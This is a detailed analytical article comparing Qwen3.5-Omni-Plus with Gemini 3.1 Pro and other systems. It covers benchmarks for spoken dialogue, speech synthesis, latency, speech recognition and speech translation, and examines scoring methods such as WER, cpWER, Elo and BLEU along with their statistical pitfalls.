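Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus gives clearly better answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro on one of the four spoken-dialogue benchmarks that the Qwen team used. On the other three, the differences are small, and each model leads on at least one. These results cover only the content of the answers, because Gemini 3.1 Pro does not produce speech.

A model can give good answers in a poor voice. In *Voice Showdown*, Gosai, Gu and colleagues had users compare anonymous models, and ranked text answers to spoken prompts separately from spoken answers. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking for text answers. The older Qwen3-Omni failed mostly because of the speech it generated.

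The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists the four dialogue benchmarks under text output. URO-Bench-pro has three separate scores:

| Benchmark | Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBench | 93.1 | 88.9 | +4.2 |
| URO-Bench-pro: understanding | 66.3 | 69.1 | −2.8 |
| URO-Bench-pro: reasoning | 86.3 | 84.0 | +2.3 |
| URO-Bench-pro: oral conversation | 99.8 | 99.2 | +0.6 |
| SpeechRole | 123.5 | 124.2 | −0.7 |
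| WildSpeech-Bench | 75.4 | 76.3 | −0.9 |

### Written questions read aloud

VoiceBench consists mostly of written questions that a speech program reads aloud. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *VoiceBench*, combined seven existing collections:

| Part | Questions | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 636 | Answer open questions | Mark from 1 to 5 |
| CommonEval | 200 | Answer open questions recorded by volunteers | Mark from 1 to 5 |
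| SD-QA | 553 | Answer factual questions in various accents | Share correct |
| OpenBookQA | 455 | Answer multiple-choice questions | Share correct |
| MMSU | 3,074 | Answer multiple-choice questions | Share correct |
| IFEval | 345 | Follow instructions about the form of the answer | Share followed |
| AdvBench | 520 | Refuse harmful requests | Share refused |

MMSU here is a spoken version of a written exam, unrelated to the speech benchmark of the same name. A language model, GPT-4o mini, gives the marks from 1 to 5 and helps check the factual answers. Simple programs score the rest. Chen and colleagues grade the text of an answer even when a model can speak, so the benchmark suits a comparison with Gemini.

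The total is the unweighted average of the seven parts, with marks out of five multiplied by 20. With this many questions, the standard error of the gap between Plus and Gemini is probably less than one point, so the 4.2-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The scoring could still explain some of the lead. Each part counts for one seventh of the total, so a 29-point difference on one part would be enough to produce the whole lead. On AdvBench, one of the seven parts, a program looks for set phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a model that refuses in other words gets no credit. There is no evidence that this happened to Gemini, but the Qwen team reports only the total, which isn't enough to rule it out.

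VoiceBench also requires little beyond recognizing the words. Chen and colleagues tested a system in which Whisper transcribed the question and GPT-4o answered the transcript. GPT-4o never received the speaker's tone, yet the system scored 87.2 in 2024, 1.7 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two scores are comparable only if the Qwen team used the same version of the test.

### Training on typed and spoken questions

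Early speech models often did much worse on spoken questions than on the same questions in text. Chen and colleagues tested several models on both the spoken and text versions of VoiceBench. VITA scored about 41 points lower on the spoken version, and the Qwen team's Qwen2-Audio scored about 9 points lower. The chain of Whisper and GPT-4o lost only 2.3 points.

The Qwen team found a "substantial gap" of this kind in Qwen3.5-Omni too, even after the model had learned from specialized teacher models. In the next training step, the model read a question, such as how to remove red wine from a carpet, and wrote an answer. It then heard the same question, and training adjusted its weights to make the written answer more likely. The team calls this on-policy distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better-performing model, which in this case is the same model with typed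 input.

This method can help the model answer spoken questions as well as it answers typed ones, but it can't teach the model much about tone. If a user says "great, another meeting", the transcript is the same whether the user is pleased or sarcastic, so the target answer is the same too. The method may account for some of Plus's lead on VoiceBench, because most of that benchmark's questions started as text and lose little in a transcript.

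The team doesn't report how much the gap narrowed. It credits this step and a later one with helping the model follow instructions, but the scores it cites are for typed instructions. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, Plus scored 52.6 and the text-and-image model Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct scored 51.1.

The later step uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates conversations and training rewards the better ones. It targets problems that appeared over several turns, such as switching languages without being asked, changing persona and forgetting earlier instructions. VoiceBench can't show whether this worked, because each of its questions stands alone.

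### Tone, role-play and everyday requests

*URO-Bench* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers more of what makes speech different from text. It has a basic track and a harder "pro" track, each with 20 test sets on understanding, reasoning and oral conversation. The pro track includes sentences that mix languages, questions about music, difficult mathematics and conversations over several turns.

The benchmark normally grades spoken replies. According to *CoSTA* (2026), a speech recognizer transcribes each reply, GPT-4o mini grades the transcript, and a separate program estimates how natural the voice sounds. Gemini's replies are text, so only the content grading can apply to both models.

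The oral conversation score doesn't test speaking here, because the Qwen team used only three of the oral tasks, and a text model can do all three. They ask for a reply in a certain style (in English or Chinese) or in a certain language. *From Text to Talk* (2025) lists the full set, which includes replying in a given emotional tone, singing and reciting tongue twisters.

Both models score above 99 on them, which leaves almost no room for a difference. The English style task has only 44 items, so if the team weighted the three tasks equally, one completely failed reply on that task would lower a model's average by 0.8 points, more than Plus's lead of 0.6.

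On the other two URO scores, Plus leads by 2.3 points in reasoning and trails by 2.8 in understanding. The average of the three scores is 84.1 for both models. Some of the tasks are small. The English set of difficult mathematical and scientific questions has 91 items, so a score of 85% on it would have a standard error of 3.7 points. Averaging over several tasks reduces this error, but gaps of two or three points could still be due to chance.

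Plus's lower understanding score is surprising because one of the understanding tasks is about music, and Plus has a large lead on the music benchmark RUL-MuchoMusic. If that lead carries over, Plus must trail on some of the other understanding tasks by more than the overall gap.

SpeechRole tests whether a model can stay in character. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechRole*, built 392 test dialogues around 98 characters from films, television and games. Half have a single turn and half have several. The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares each reply with a reference reply and rates both from 1 to 10. It does this with three versions of the reference, each in a different synthetic voice, and the score for a dialogue is

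score = average of (rating of the model's reply / rating of the reference).

The Qwen team apparently multiplies the average ratio by 100, so a score can exceed 100. If the judge gives a model's reply 9 each time and the three references 7, 8 and 6, the ratios are 1.29, 1.13 and 1.50, and the score is 130.

Averaging ratios favours the model over the reference, so a score of 124 does not necessarily mean that the model's replies were 24% better. Suppose a model scores 8 to the reference's 4 in one dialogue, and 4 to the reference's 8 in another. Their totals are equal, but the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average to 1.25, or a score of 125. Every model in the comparison benefits from this bias.

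Plus and Gemini are 0.7 points apart. If scores typically varied by 30 points from dialogue to dialogue, the standard error of the gap would be about 2 points, so this is effectively a tie. Jiang and colleagues also checked the judge against three human experts and found that it ranked pairs of models in the same order as the experts 71% to 96% of the time, depending on language and criterion. If the Qwen team kept the same judge, it could also have favoured the newer Gemini for writing in a style similar to its own.

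Four of the eight SpeechRole criteria concern the voice: fluency, naturalness, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and emotion. Gemini 3.1 Pro does not produce speech, so the team must have either left these criteria out or had another program read Gemini's replies aloud. The technical report does not specify which.

*WildSpeech-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of the four to everyday use. It uses 1,000 short questions from real conversations with ChatGPT, converted to speech in voices of different ages, with background noise added to test robustness. Two native speakers recorded another 100 questions in which pauses, stress, tone, stuttering or similar-sounding words matter. In one, about a musician performing for fans, a pause determines whether the musician or the fans are on stage.

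Each spoken reply is usually transcribed three times, and GPT-4o mini rates each transcript from 1 to 10. The three ratings are then averaged. The judge's instructions are designed not to reward long answers, which are tiring to listen to. The Qwen team's scores appear to be these ratings multiplied by ten, which would put Gemini ahead by 0.09 points on the original scale. If ratings typically vary by two points from question to question, that lead is about one standard error.

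The 100 recorded questions do separate systems that hear tone from those that only read a transcript. On questions about stress, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio scored 5.2 out of 10 and a chain of separate programs scored 3.0. But these questions are a small part of the total, and the Qwen team gives no separate scores for them.

Zhang and colleagues also criticize VoiceBench for using requests that people rarely speak, such as one for a film review entirely in lower case. They found that their own grading agreed better with human experts than VoiceBench's did. They were promoting a competing benchmark, but their criticism of the questions is fair. Plus's one clear win is on questions written for text models, and its lead disappears on questions closer to ordinary conversation.

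When discussing the results, the Qwen team fairly says that Plus "significantly outperforms" Gemini on VoiceBench and matches it on the other benchmarks. The broader claim in the introduction, that Plus surpasses Gemini in dialogue, depends almost entirely on VoiceBench.

### How clear is the voice?

To test the voice, the team had Plus read a text aloud, ran the speech through a recognizer and compared the transcript with the text. The word error rate (WER) measures how intelligible the speech is to a machine, not whether the voice is pleasant. The technical report includes no ratings by human listeners. None of these WER results appears to be part of the 215.

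The broadest comparison uses preset voices, the fixed voices that a company offers its customers. The rivals are the speech preview of Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-Audio, and systems from two speech companies, ElevenLabs and MiniMax. These are some of the error rates, in percent, with an average added for all 29 languages:

| Language | Plus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-Audio | ElevenLabs | MiniMax |
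|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Korean | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| German | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Czech | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Danish | 7.2 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Icelandic | 10.3 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 25.1 | 33.4 |
| Average of 29 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

Plus has the lowest error rate in 10 of the 29 languages, ElevenLabs in eight, MiniMax in five, Gemini 2.5 Pro in four and GPT-Audio in two. Plus is ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 17 languages and behind it in 12. Plus's strongest results are in Japanese and Korean, and it has the highest error rate of the five systems in Russian, Czech, Swedish and Danish. Plus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-Audio have almost identical averages, which suggests that the best choice depends on the language.

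ElevenLabs' poor average comes mainly from Thai, Vietnamese and Hebrew, where its error rates ranged from 83% to 115%, probably because its model was not designed for those languages. The test also used only one voice from each rival, and MiniMax's was an English narrator, which may have put it at a disadvantage in other languages.

In voice cloning, a model imitates a speaker from a short recording. Nine of Plus's 22 wins in this test are against human recordings alone, because the technical report has MiniMax and ElevenLabs scores for only 20 of the 29 languages.

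A synthetic voice can score better than a human one because the test counts the recognizer's mistakes against the speaker. People have accents, hesitate, misread words and record in noisy rooms, while synthetic speech is usually clean and regular, which makes it easier to transcribe. In Hebrew, the recognizer's error rate was 16.2% on the human recordings and 7.9% on Plus's cloned voices, but this doesn't mean that Plus speaks better Hebrew than the people it imitates.

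The preset-voice results make those nine wins less impressive. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-Audio also had lower error rates than the human recordings in all nine languages. Plus's preset voice did so in only seven, and it beat all four rivals in only two, Tagalog and Persian. If the cloning test had included commercial rivals for these languages, Plus would probably have won fewer than 22.

A cloned voice should also resemble the original. To measure this, a program converts the original and cloned recordings into lists of numbers that describe each voice, then calculates how similar the lists are, with 1 as the maximum. Plus scored higher than both MiniMax and ElevenLabs in 15 of the 20 languages. In English, Plus scored 0.83, compared with 0.76 for MiniMax and 0.61 for ElevenLabs. These scores are better evidence for Plus's cloning than the figure of 22.

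Two smaller tests gave similar results. On SEED, a voice-cloning test with many research systems, Plus had the lowest error rate in English (1.26%) but came third in Chinese (0.99%), behind CosyVoice 3 and MiniMax. In the other test, a cloned voice speaks a different language from the one in the sample. Plus was best in 11 of the 12 language combinations in the table (the text gives 10). Its error rate from Chinese to Korean was 4.0%, compared with 14.4% for CosyVoice 3. However, this test compared Plus only with other Alibaba models.

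### The delay before speech

A late reply makes a conversation awkward, even if the answer is good and the voice is clear. The Qwen team calculated a delay for Plus of 435 milliseconds with sound input and 651 milliseconds with video. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives no figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The delay rises to 955 milliseconds for sound and 1,980 for video when the system handles eight requests at once. The team calls these figures theoretical and obtained them on its own internal software, so customers who connect over the internet will usually wait longer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured 2.64 seconds for the live version of Plus.

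Live conversation benefits from a delay below 500 milliseconds, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus's theoretical delay meets that target only for audio input with a single user. OpenAI's later GPT-Realtime-2 missed it, with delays of 1.12 to 2.33 seconds depending on how much it reasoned.

### Later systems for live conversation

Alibaba has since released separate models for live conversation. The first of these rivals to Google's and OpenAI's newer voice systems, Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime, came out on 15 July 2026, as reported in 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴发布实时语音交互对话模型Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime*. These are its results and those of three competitors in early December, from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*:

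| System | Spoken reasoning | Turn-taking | Agent tasks | User preference | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime Plus | 99.2% | 98.4% | 54.6% | 844 | 1.54 s |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 98.3% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 949 | 0.39 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7% | 96.1% | 30.1% | 1063 | 1.18 s |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 90.1% | 94.9% | 74.5% | 984 | 1.34 s |

The reasoning test consists of difficult spoken questions. The turn-taking test measures whether a system waits through a pause, reacts to an interruption and keeps talking when the user only says "mm-hmm". In the agent tasks, a system must carry out requests from a simulated caller. GPT-Live-1 received extra instructions for these tasks, so its score is not fully comparable.

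User preference comes from blind live conversations about tasks such as booking a dental appointment, as Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* explains. The numbers are Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Under the usual formula, the expected share of wins for a system with rating A against one with rating B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Users would therefore prefer Gemini 3.8 Live to Alibaba's model in about 78% of conversations, even though Alibaba's model scores higher on reasoning, turn-taking and agent tasks.

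Extra reasoning doesn't guarantee a higher preference rating. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking can work on a task in the background while it talks, according to Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue*. It scores 68.6% on agent tasks, more than twice the score of the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Live, but its preference rating is 136 points lower.

In September, Alibaba updated its live model and its speech generator as part of the Qwen-Audio-3.1 series. It cut the price of live conversation by about 85% and of speech generation by about 70%, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-3.1系列语音大模型，全线降价最高达95%* (2026). The series also includes a model that generates voices, sound effects and background noise together, for uses such as podcasts and audiobooks.

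Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live followed on 30 November. It listens while it speaks, so a user can add a detail mid-answer, and it passes slow tasks to a second model while the conversation continues. 凤凰网科技's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026) reports that the model took its turn correctly in 99.2% of smooth handovers and kept talking through 96.9% of short interjections such as "mm-hmm".

On a test called FDB-V3, Qwen3.5-Omni's F-score for using software tools was 92.1, but it completed only 58.0% of tasks on the first attempt. One wrong step can make a task fail even when every other step is right. The article gives no scores for Google's or OpenAI's models on the same test.

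## Does it transcribe speech more accurately?

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus makes far fewer errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in Chinese and slightly fewer in most European and East Asian languages. In English, the better model depends on the recordings. Gemini is better in Hindi, Arabic and Persian, and probably in most of the languages the Qwen team left out.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* has eight recognition benchmarks, and Plus beats Gemini on all of them. These are the error rates in percent, based on characters for Chinese and on words for most other languages:

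| Benchmark | Recordings | Plus | Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS | Sentences read aloud, average of 60 languages | 6.55 | 10.75 | 7.32 |
| Common Voice 15, Chinese | Volunteers, mainland Mandarin | 3.46 | 4.25 | 8.59 |
| | Volunteers, Cantonese | 1.95 | 3.45 | 13.40 |
| | Volunteers, Taiwanese Mandarin | 2.27 | 2.68 | 6.78 |
| Common Voice 15, English | Volunteers | 4.83 | 5.90 | 8.73 |
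| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks, easier speakers | 1.11 | 1.30 | 3.36 |
| | Audiobooks, harder speakers | 2.23 | 2.43 | 4.41 |
| WenetSpeech | Mandarin from the internet | 4.30 | 4.41 | 11.53 |
| | Mandarin in meetings | 5.84 | 5.51 | 14.21 |
| KeSpeech | Mandarin and eight of its dialects | 3.46 | 4.47 | 23.67 |
| MIR-1K | Chinese singing, voice only | 4.56 | 4.94 | 8.76 |
| Opencpop | Chinese pop songs | 1.49 | 1.11 | 6.83 |

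The gap varies widely by benchmark. On FLEURS, Gemini makes about eight more errors than Plus per 1,000 words. On KeSpeech, Plus gets about one character in 29 wrong, while Gemini gets almost one in four wrong.

The smaller Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash beats Plus on the WenetSpeech meetings and on Opencpop, but by less than 0.4 points each time. Plus's own scores have changed by more than that. In September, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reported a 4.8% error rate for Plus on the same meetings, a full point lower than in April.

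Plus's FLEURS average moved the other way, from 6.55% to 7.2% on the same 60 languages. The team may have changed the prompt, the scoring or the model. The change is almost as large as Plus's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, so that lead depends on whether the team tested and scored both models in exactly the same way. The gaps on the Chinese benchmarks are much too large for a change of this size to matter.

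### Results by language

FLEURS is the only one of the eight benchmarks that covers many languages. Some of the results, in percent:

| Language | Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| French | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Japanese | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Danish | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Cantonese | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| Asturian | 15.8 | 23.7 |
| Tajik | 10.0 | 20.4 |
| English | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Estonian | 6.7 | 4.9 |
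| Latvian | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Arabic | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Persian | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Hindi | 9.7 | 4.5 |

Plus leads in every East and Southeast Asian language in the test, including Korean and Javanese, and in all five Nordic languages. It also leads in German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Dutch, but by about a point or less. Gemini leads in 17 languages, though by only 0.1 points in Catalan, Galician, Kazakh and Macedonian. Among South Asian languages, Gemini leads in Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam, and Plus leads in Bengali, Urdu, Gujarati, Punjabi and Kannada.

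Tajik, Asturian and Bengali account for about half of Plus's lead in the average, so the median gap is a better guide to a typical language. The median gap is 0.6 points in Plus's favour, or six words in 1,000, which few users would notice.

A few extreme results can also hide Plus's strengths. In its *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese speech technology company iFlytek compared its own model with Plus and Gemini, and averaged the results for 14 major languages separately. Plus has a lower error rate than Gemini in 11 of them, but its average across the 14 is slightly higher (3.47% against 3.36%) because of its results in Hindi and Arabic.

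The Hindi results are unusual because Google's two models in the table have error rates of 4.5% and 5.6%, while Plus, Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-Transcribe are all between 9.7% and 12.0%. Google may have better Hindi recordings, or its models may follow the spelling in the FLEURS transcripts more closely. Google researchers created FLEURS, so the second explanation is plausible too.

The choice of 60 languages also favours Plus. FLEURS covers about 100, and iFlytek reported average error rates of 20.09% for Gemini and 28.66% for Plus on 64 less common ones. The Qwen team's table includes 29 of these 64 but not the other 35, such as Welsh, Amharic, Zulu and Nepali. If iFlytek's scores for the 29 match that table, the average error rate on the other 35 is about 46% for Plus and 29% for Gemini. Plus's poor results are unsurprising, since most of the 35 are not among the 74 languages that the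 Qwen team lists for speech input, but Gemini is still the better choice for someone who needs one of them.

iFlytek also used private recordings from settings such as meetings and voice assistants, and the order of the two models changed. In the 14 major languages, Plus was ahead, with 10.86% against 13.37%. In 18 less common ones, including Czech, Swahili and Bengali, Gemini was ahead, with 12.06% against 18.26%, although Plus leads on FLEURS in nearly the same group. iFlytek has an interest in making its own model look good, but less reason to favour either of the other two. A lead on sentences read aloud is therefore a poor guide to everyday speech.

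### Why are the gaps so large in Chinese?

On the Mandarin sentences in FLEURS, Gemini makes about a quarter more errors than Plus (3.6% against 2.9%). On the other Mandarin benchmarks, it makes two to seven times as many.

Dialects explain part of the gap. The largest error ratios are on KeSpeech and on the Cantonese part of Common Voice, where Gemini makes almost seven times as many errors as Plus. The Qwen team lists 39 Chinese dialects and regional accents that Plus can recognize, and Plus also has a large lead in Cantonese on FLEURS. But Gemini also makes more than four times as many errors on Opencpop and about two and a half times as many on WenetSpeech, neither of which is mainly a test of dialects.

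The amount of training data is another possible explanation, but Plus has no consistent lead in English, which had the same share of the data as Chinese. The team trained Plus's audio encoder, the part that processes sound, on 40 million hours of recordings, with a 3.5 to 3.5 to 3 ratio of Chinese to English to other languages. If these are shares of the hours, the recordings included 14 million hours each of Chinese and English.

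iFlytek's model, Spark-Audio 1.0, is further evidence against this explanation. It learned from 13 million hours of audio in all languages, about a tenth of what Qwen3.5-Omni used across all its training. Yet its error rate is 4.71% on KeSpeech, and 4.97% and 6.38% on the two parts of WenetSpeech, all fairly close to Plus.

The Chinese models tested on WenetSpeech make fewer errors than the American ones. Qwen's Plus and Flash, Spark-Audio, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite all have error rates between 4% and 7%. In the Qwen team's September tests, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had error rates of 14.2% and 16.7%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had 68.2% and 42.6%. The gap seems to come more from something Chinese developers share, such as training recordings or transcription style, than from anything particular to Qwen.

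### Training on the same collections

Public speech collections usually have a large part for training and a small part for testing. WenetSpeech has more than 10,000 hours of Mandarin in total, and LibriSpeech, Common Voice and KeSpeech also include training recordings. Training on these is legitimate and common, but it teaches a model the collection's accents, microphones and transcription conventions, such as how to write numbers and whether to include hesitations. The model then has an advantage on the test part that does not carry over to other speech. FLEURS gives less of this advantage because it was designed for learning from few examples, so its training part is small.

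The technical report does not name the collections the team used. The English results are at least consistent with this explanation. LibriSpeech and FLEURS are both recordings of people reading aloud, but Plus's error rate is 1.11% on the easier part of LibriSpeech and 3.2% on FLEURS. Gemini's rates are much closer together, at 3.36% and 2.7%. If LibriSpeech were simply easier, Gemini should also do better on it than on FLEURS.

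Results on other English tests are mixed. iFlytek found that Gemini had a lower error rate on TED talks (8.33% against 11.10%), while Plus had a lower error rate on speech by non-native speakers (10.43% against 16.58%).

Private recordings are a better test, because a model cannot have trained on them unless their owner shared them. On iFlytek's general collection of Chinese speech, Plus had an error rate of 7.45% and Gemini 10.52%. Gemini made 1.4 times as many errors, a much smaller ratio than on any of the public Chinese benchmarks except FLEURS. Together with the FLEURS result, this suggests that Plus has a substantial lead in ordinary Mandarin, with about 20% to 30% fewer errors.

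Gemini has a serious weakness with faint Chinese speech. On iFlytek's low-volume recordings, its error rate was 57.72%, against 25.83% for Plus and 23.62% for Flash. On AISHELL6-Whisper, which contains whispered and normal Mandarin, its error rate was 14.62%, against 2.36% for Plus. Training on public collections cannot explain the low-volume result, because iFlytek's recordings are private.

Plus could also have learned the style of public transcripts indirectly. An earlier Alibaba model, Qwen3-ASR, transcribed the 40 million hours of recordings used to train the encoder. If Qwen3-ASR writes Mandarin the way the public benchmarks do, Plus probably does too. Plus would also have learned some of Qwen3-ASR's mistakes. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) warns that models with similar scores on public benchmarks can differ greatly in real use.

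### Correct words that count as errors

A transcript can contain every spoken word and still have a high error rate. Suppose a speaker says "they say this question is very simple" in Mandarin. The official transcript uses simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, but the model writes the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Official transcript | 他们说这个问题很简单 |
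| Model's transcript | 他們說這個問題很簡單 |

Only 他 and 很 are the same in both. A program that compares the characters counts eight substitutions out of ten, a character error rate of 80%. If it first converts the model's text to simplified characters, the error rate is zero. Researchers call this kind of preparation text normalization.

Numbers need the same care, because the scoring program can count a correct number as wrong when its format differs. The sentence 我今年二十五岁 ("I am 25 this year") has seven characters. If the model writes 25 in digits, the program counts two substitutions and one deletion, for an error rate of 43%.

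The Qwen team mentions converting transcripts to simplified characters only for MIR-1K. If it did not do so for the other benchmarks, some of Gemini's errors may be correct words written in traditional characters. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Even at the 80% rate in the example, a quarter of Gemini's KeSpeech transcripts would have to be in traditional characters to add 20 points. Gemini also does better on Taiwanese Mandarin, which is normally written in traditional characters, than on mainland Mandarin, so its transcripts seem to be in the right script most of the time.

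Scoring rules also affect error rates in English. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) scored dictation systems with and without counting errors in capitals and punctuation. On the same quiet-room recordings, counting them raised Gemini's error rate from 6.9% to 9.1% and a Qwen recognizer's from 13.6% to 21.6%, which nearly doubled the gap.

A general model like Gemini may also tidy what people say. If someone says "um I I think we should leave at nine" and the model writes "I think we should leave at nine", it has left out two of nine words, an error rate of 22%. Most readers would prefer the tidy version, but it scores worse on a benchmark that uses verbatim transcripts.

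*Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) found that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused to transcribe some recordings, added descriptions of sounds and in one case repeated part of its instructions. If Gemini 3.1 Pro does the same, this could explain some of its errors on WenetSpeech, which includes spontaneous speech. It would explain much less on LibriSpeech, whose audiobook readers rarely hesitate.

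The technical report gives only the total error rate, without separate counts of substitutions, deletions and insertions. Those counts would help show whether a model is tidying up the speech or mishearing it, since tidying causes mostly deletions and mishearing causes mostly substitutions.

### Conversations with several speakers

None of the eight benchmarks requires a model to identify who is speaking, which is essential for meeting minutes. The Qwen team tested this in September with cpWER, a stricter form of word error rate. To calculate it, a program collects the words that the model assigned to each speaker, tries every way of matching the model's speakers with the real ones, and keeps the match with the fewest errors.

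Suppose two people say 500 words each, and a model transcribes all 1,000 correctly but assigns them all to one person. That counts as 500 extra words for that person and 500 missing words for the other, so the cpWER is 1,000 errors over 1,000 spoken words, or 100%.

On four collections of conversations, Plus had a cpWER, an error rate that also counts words credited to the wrong speaker, between 63.9% and 100%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better on all four, with 26.6% to 56.9%, and Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash had 11.2% to 17.2%. Plus's low error rate on the WenetSpeech meetings therefore does not make it a good choice for recording who said what. The team gave no scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro on these collections.

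### Independent rankings and later models

Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in an independent ranking of English transcription in April, with an error rate of 2.9% when reasoning was set to high (Artificial Analysis, 2026). ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, a system built for transcription, led with 2.3%. Google had not trained its Gemini 3 models specifically for transcription, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis updated speech to text benchmark*. An earlier Alibaba recognizer, Qwen3 ASR Flash, was near the bottom with 5.9%.

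The current version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* bases half of its score on private recordings, which developers cannot train on, and half on corrected versions of two public collections, VoxPopuli and Earnings22. For the private half, Artificial Analysis (2026) had people read out 469 scripted passages like those users say to voice assistants, about 250 minutes in all. Gemini ranks high on this leaderboard, so its LibriSpeech results are less likely to reflect a general weakness in English.

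Alibaba has since caught up with a dedicated speech recognizer, Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR, which came first in Artificial Analysis's July ranking, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里Qwen-Audio-3.0语音模型上线* (2026). Alibaba Cloud made it available to developers on 17 August.

Newer or more specialized models don't always transcribe speech more accurately than Plus. *ScreenASR-Bench* (2026) tests how much seeing the screen helps a model transcribe speech, but it also includes results from sound alone. In those results, ByteDance's Seed-ASR-2.0 had an error rate of 4.82%, Plus 5.12% and Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR 6.36%. In the Qwen team's own test on the 60 FLEURS languages, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash had an error rate of 9.3%, higher than Plus (7.2%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (7.9%).

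## Does it translate speech better?

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro when translating speech from English or Chinese. When translating into English or Chinese, the two score almost the same on average, but Gemini scores far higher on speech in Swahili and most South Asian languages. Some of Plus's overall lead comes from Cantonese, where Gemini may lose points for writing a different form of Chinese than the answer key uses.

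The tests again use sentences from FLEURS, this time in 59 languages, with English or Chinese always on one side of the translation.

### How BLEU works

To calculate BLEU, a program finds the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference translation (p₁), then the shares of its two-, three- and four-word sequences that do (p₂, p₃ and p₄). The score is

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

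where B is a penalty for short translations. With r words in the reference and c in the translation, B is e^(1 − r/c) if the translation is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise. For a whole test, the program adds up the matches from all the sentences before it calculates the shares.

Suppose the reference is "The ferry to the island leaves at seven every morning". Three possible translations would score as follows:

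| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | B | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry to the island departs at seven each morning | 8/10 | 5/9 | 3/8 | 2/7 | 1 | 47 |
| The ferry to the island leaves at eleven every morning | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 4/7 | 1 | 71 |
| The ferry to the island leaves at seven | 8/8 | 7/7 | 6/6 | 5/5 | 0.78 | 78 |

The first translation is correct but has the lowest score, because "departs" and "each" break up the word sequences that match the reference. The second scores higher, though its error would make a passenger miss the ferry. Over hundreds of sentences, such mismatches between score and quality partly cancel out, but a model that usually words its translations more freely than the reference will still lose points.

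The score also depends on how the program splits a text into words, so scores in different languages are not comparable. Plus scores 65.4 translating from English into Thai and 13.7 into Azerbaijani. Thai has no spaces between words, so the program probably splits it into small units that match easily. Azerbaijani can express a whole phrase in one word (*evlərimizdə* means "in our houses"), and one wrong ending makes the whole word count as a mismatch. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* does not say how the team split the texts. If the team used the same method for both models, their scores in the same language are still comparable.

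### Four averages and one headline figure

In the technical report, Plus scores 32.8 overall and Gemini scores 32.1. The overall score combines four averages, shown here with the number of languages in which each model leads. The numbers in brackets count only leads of at least one point, since smaller ones could easily be due to chance.

| Direction | Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus leads | Gemini leads | Ties |
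|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English | 33.8 | 31.8 | 47 (35) | 8 (3) | 3 |
| From Chinese | 21.4 | 19.6 | 56 (43) | 2 (0) | 0 |
| Into English | 37.0 | 37.4 | 33 (18) | 24 (19) | 0 |
| Into Chinese | 38.9 | 39.4 | 21 (10) | 35 (20) | 2 |

The counts leave out Macedonian into English.

In its main audio table, the team first averages the two directions for each language. This gives Plus (33.8 + 37.0) / 2 = 35.4 and Gemini 34.6 for English, and 30.2 and 29.5 respectively for Chinese. The headline figure is the average of the English and Chinese results. Plus's 0.7-point lead is therefore the average of two leads of about two points and two deficits of about half a point.

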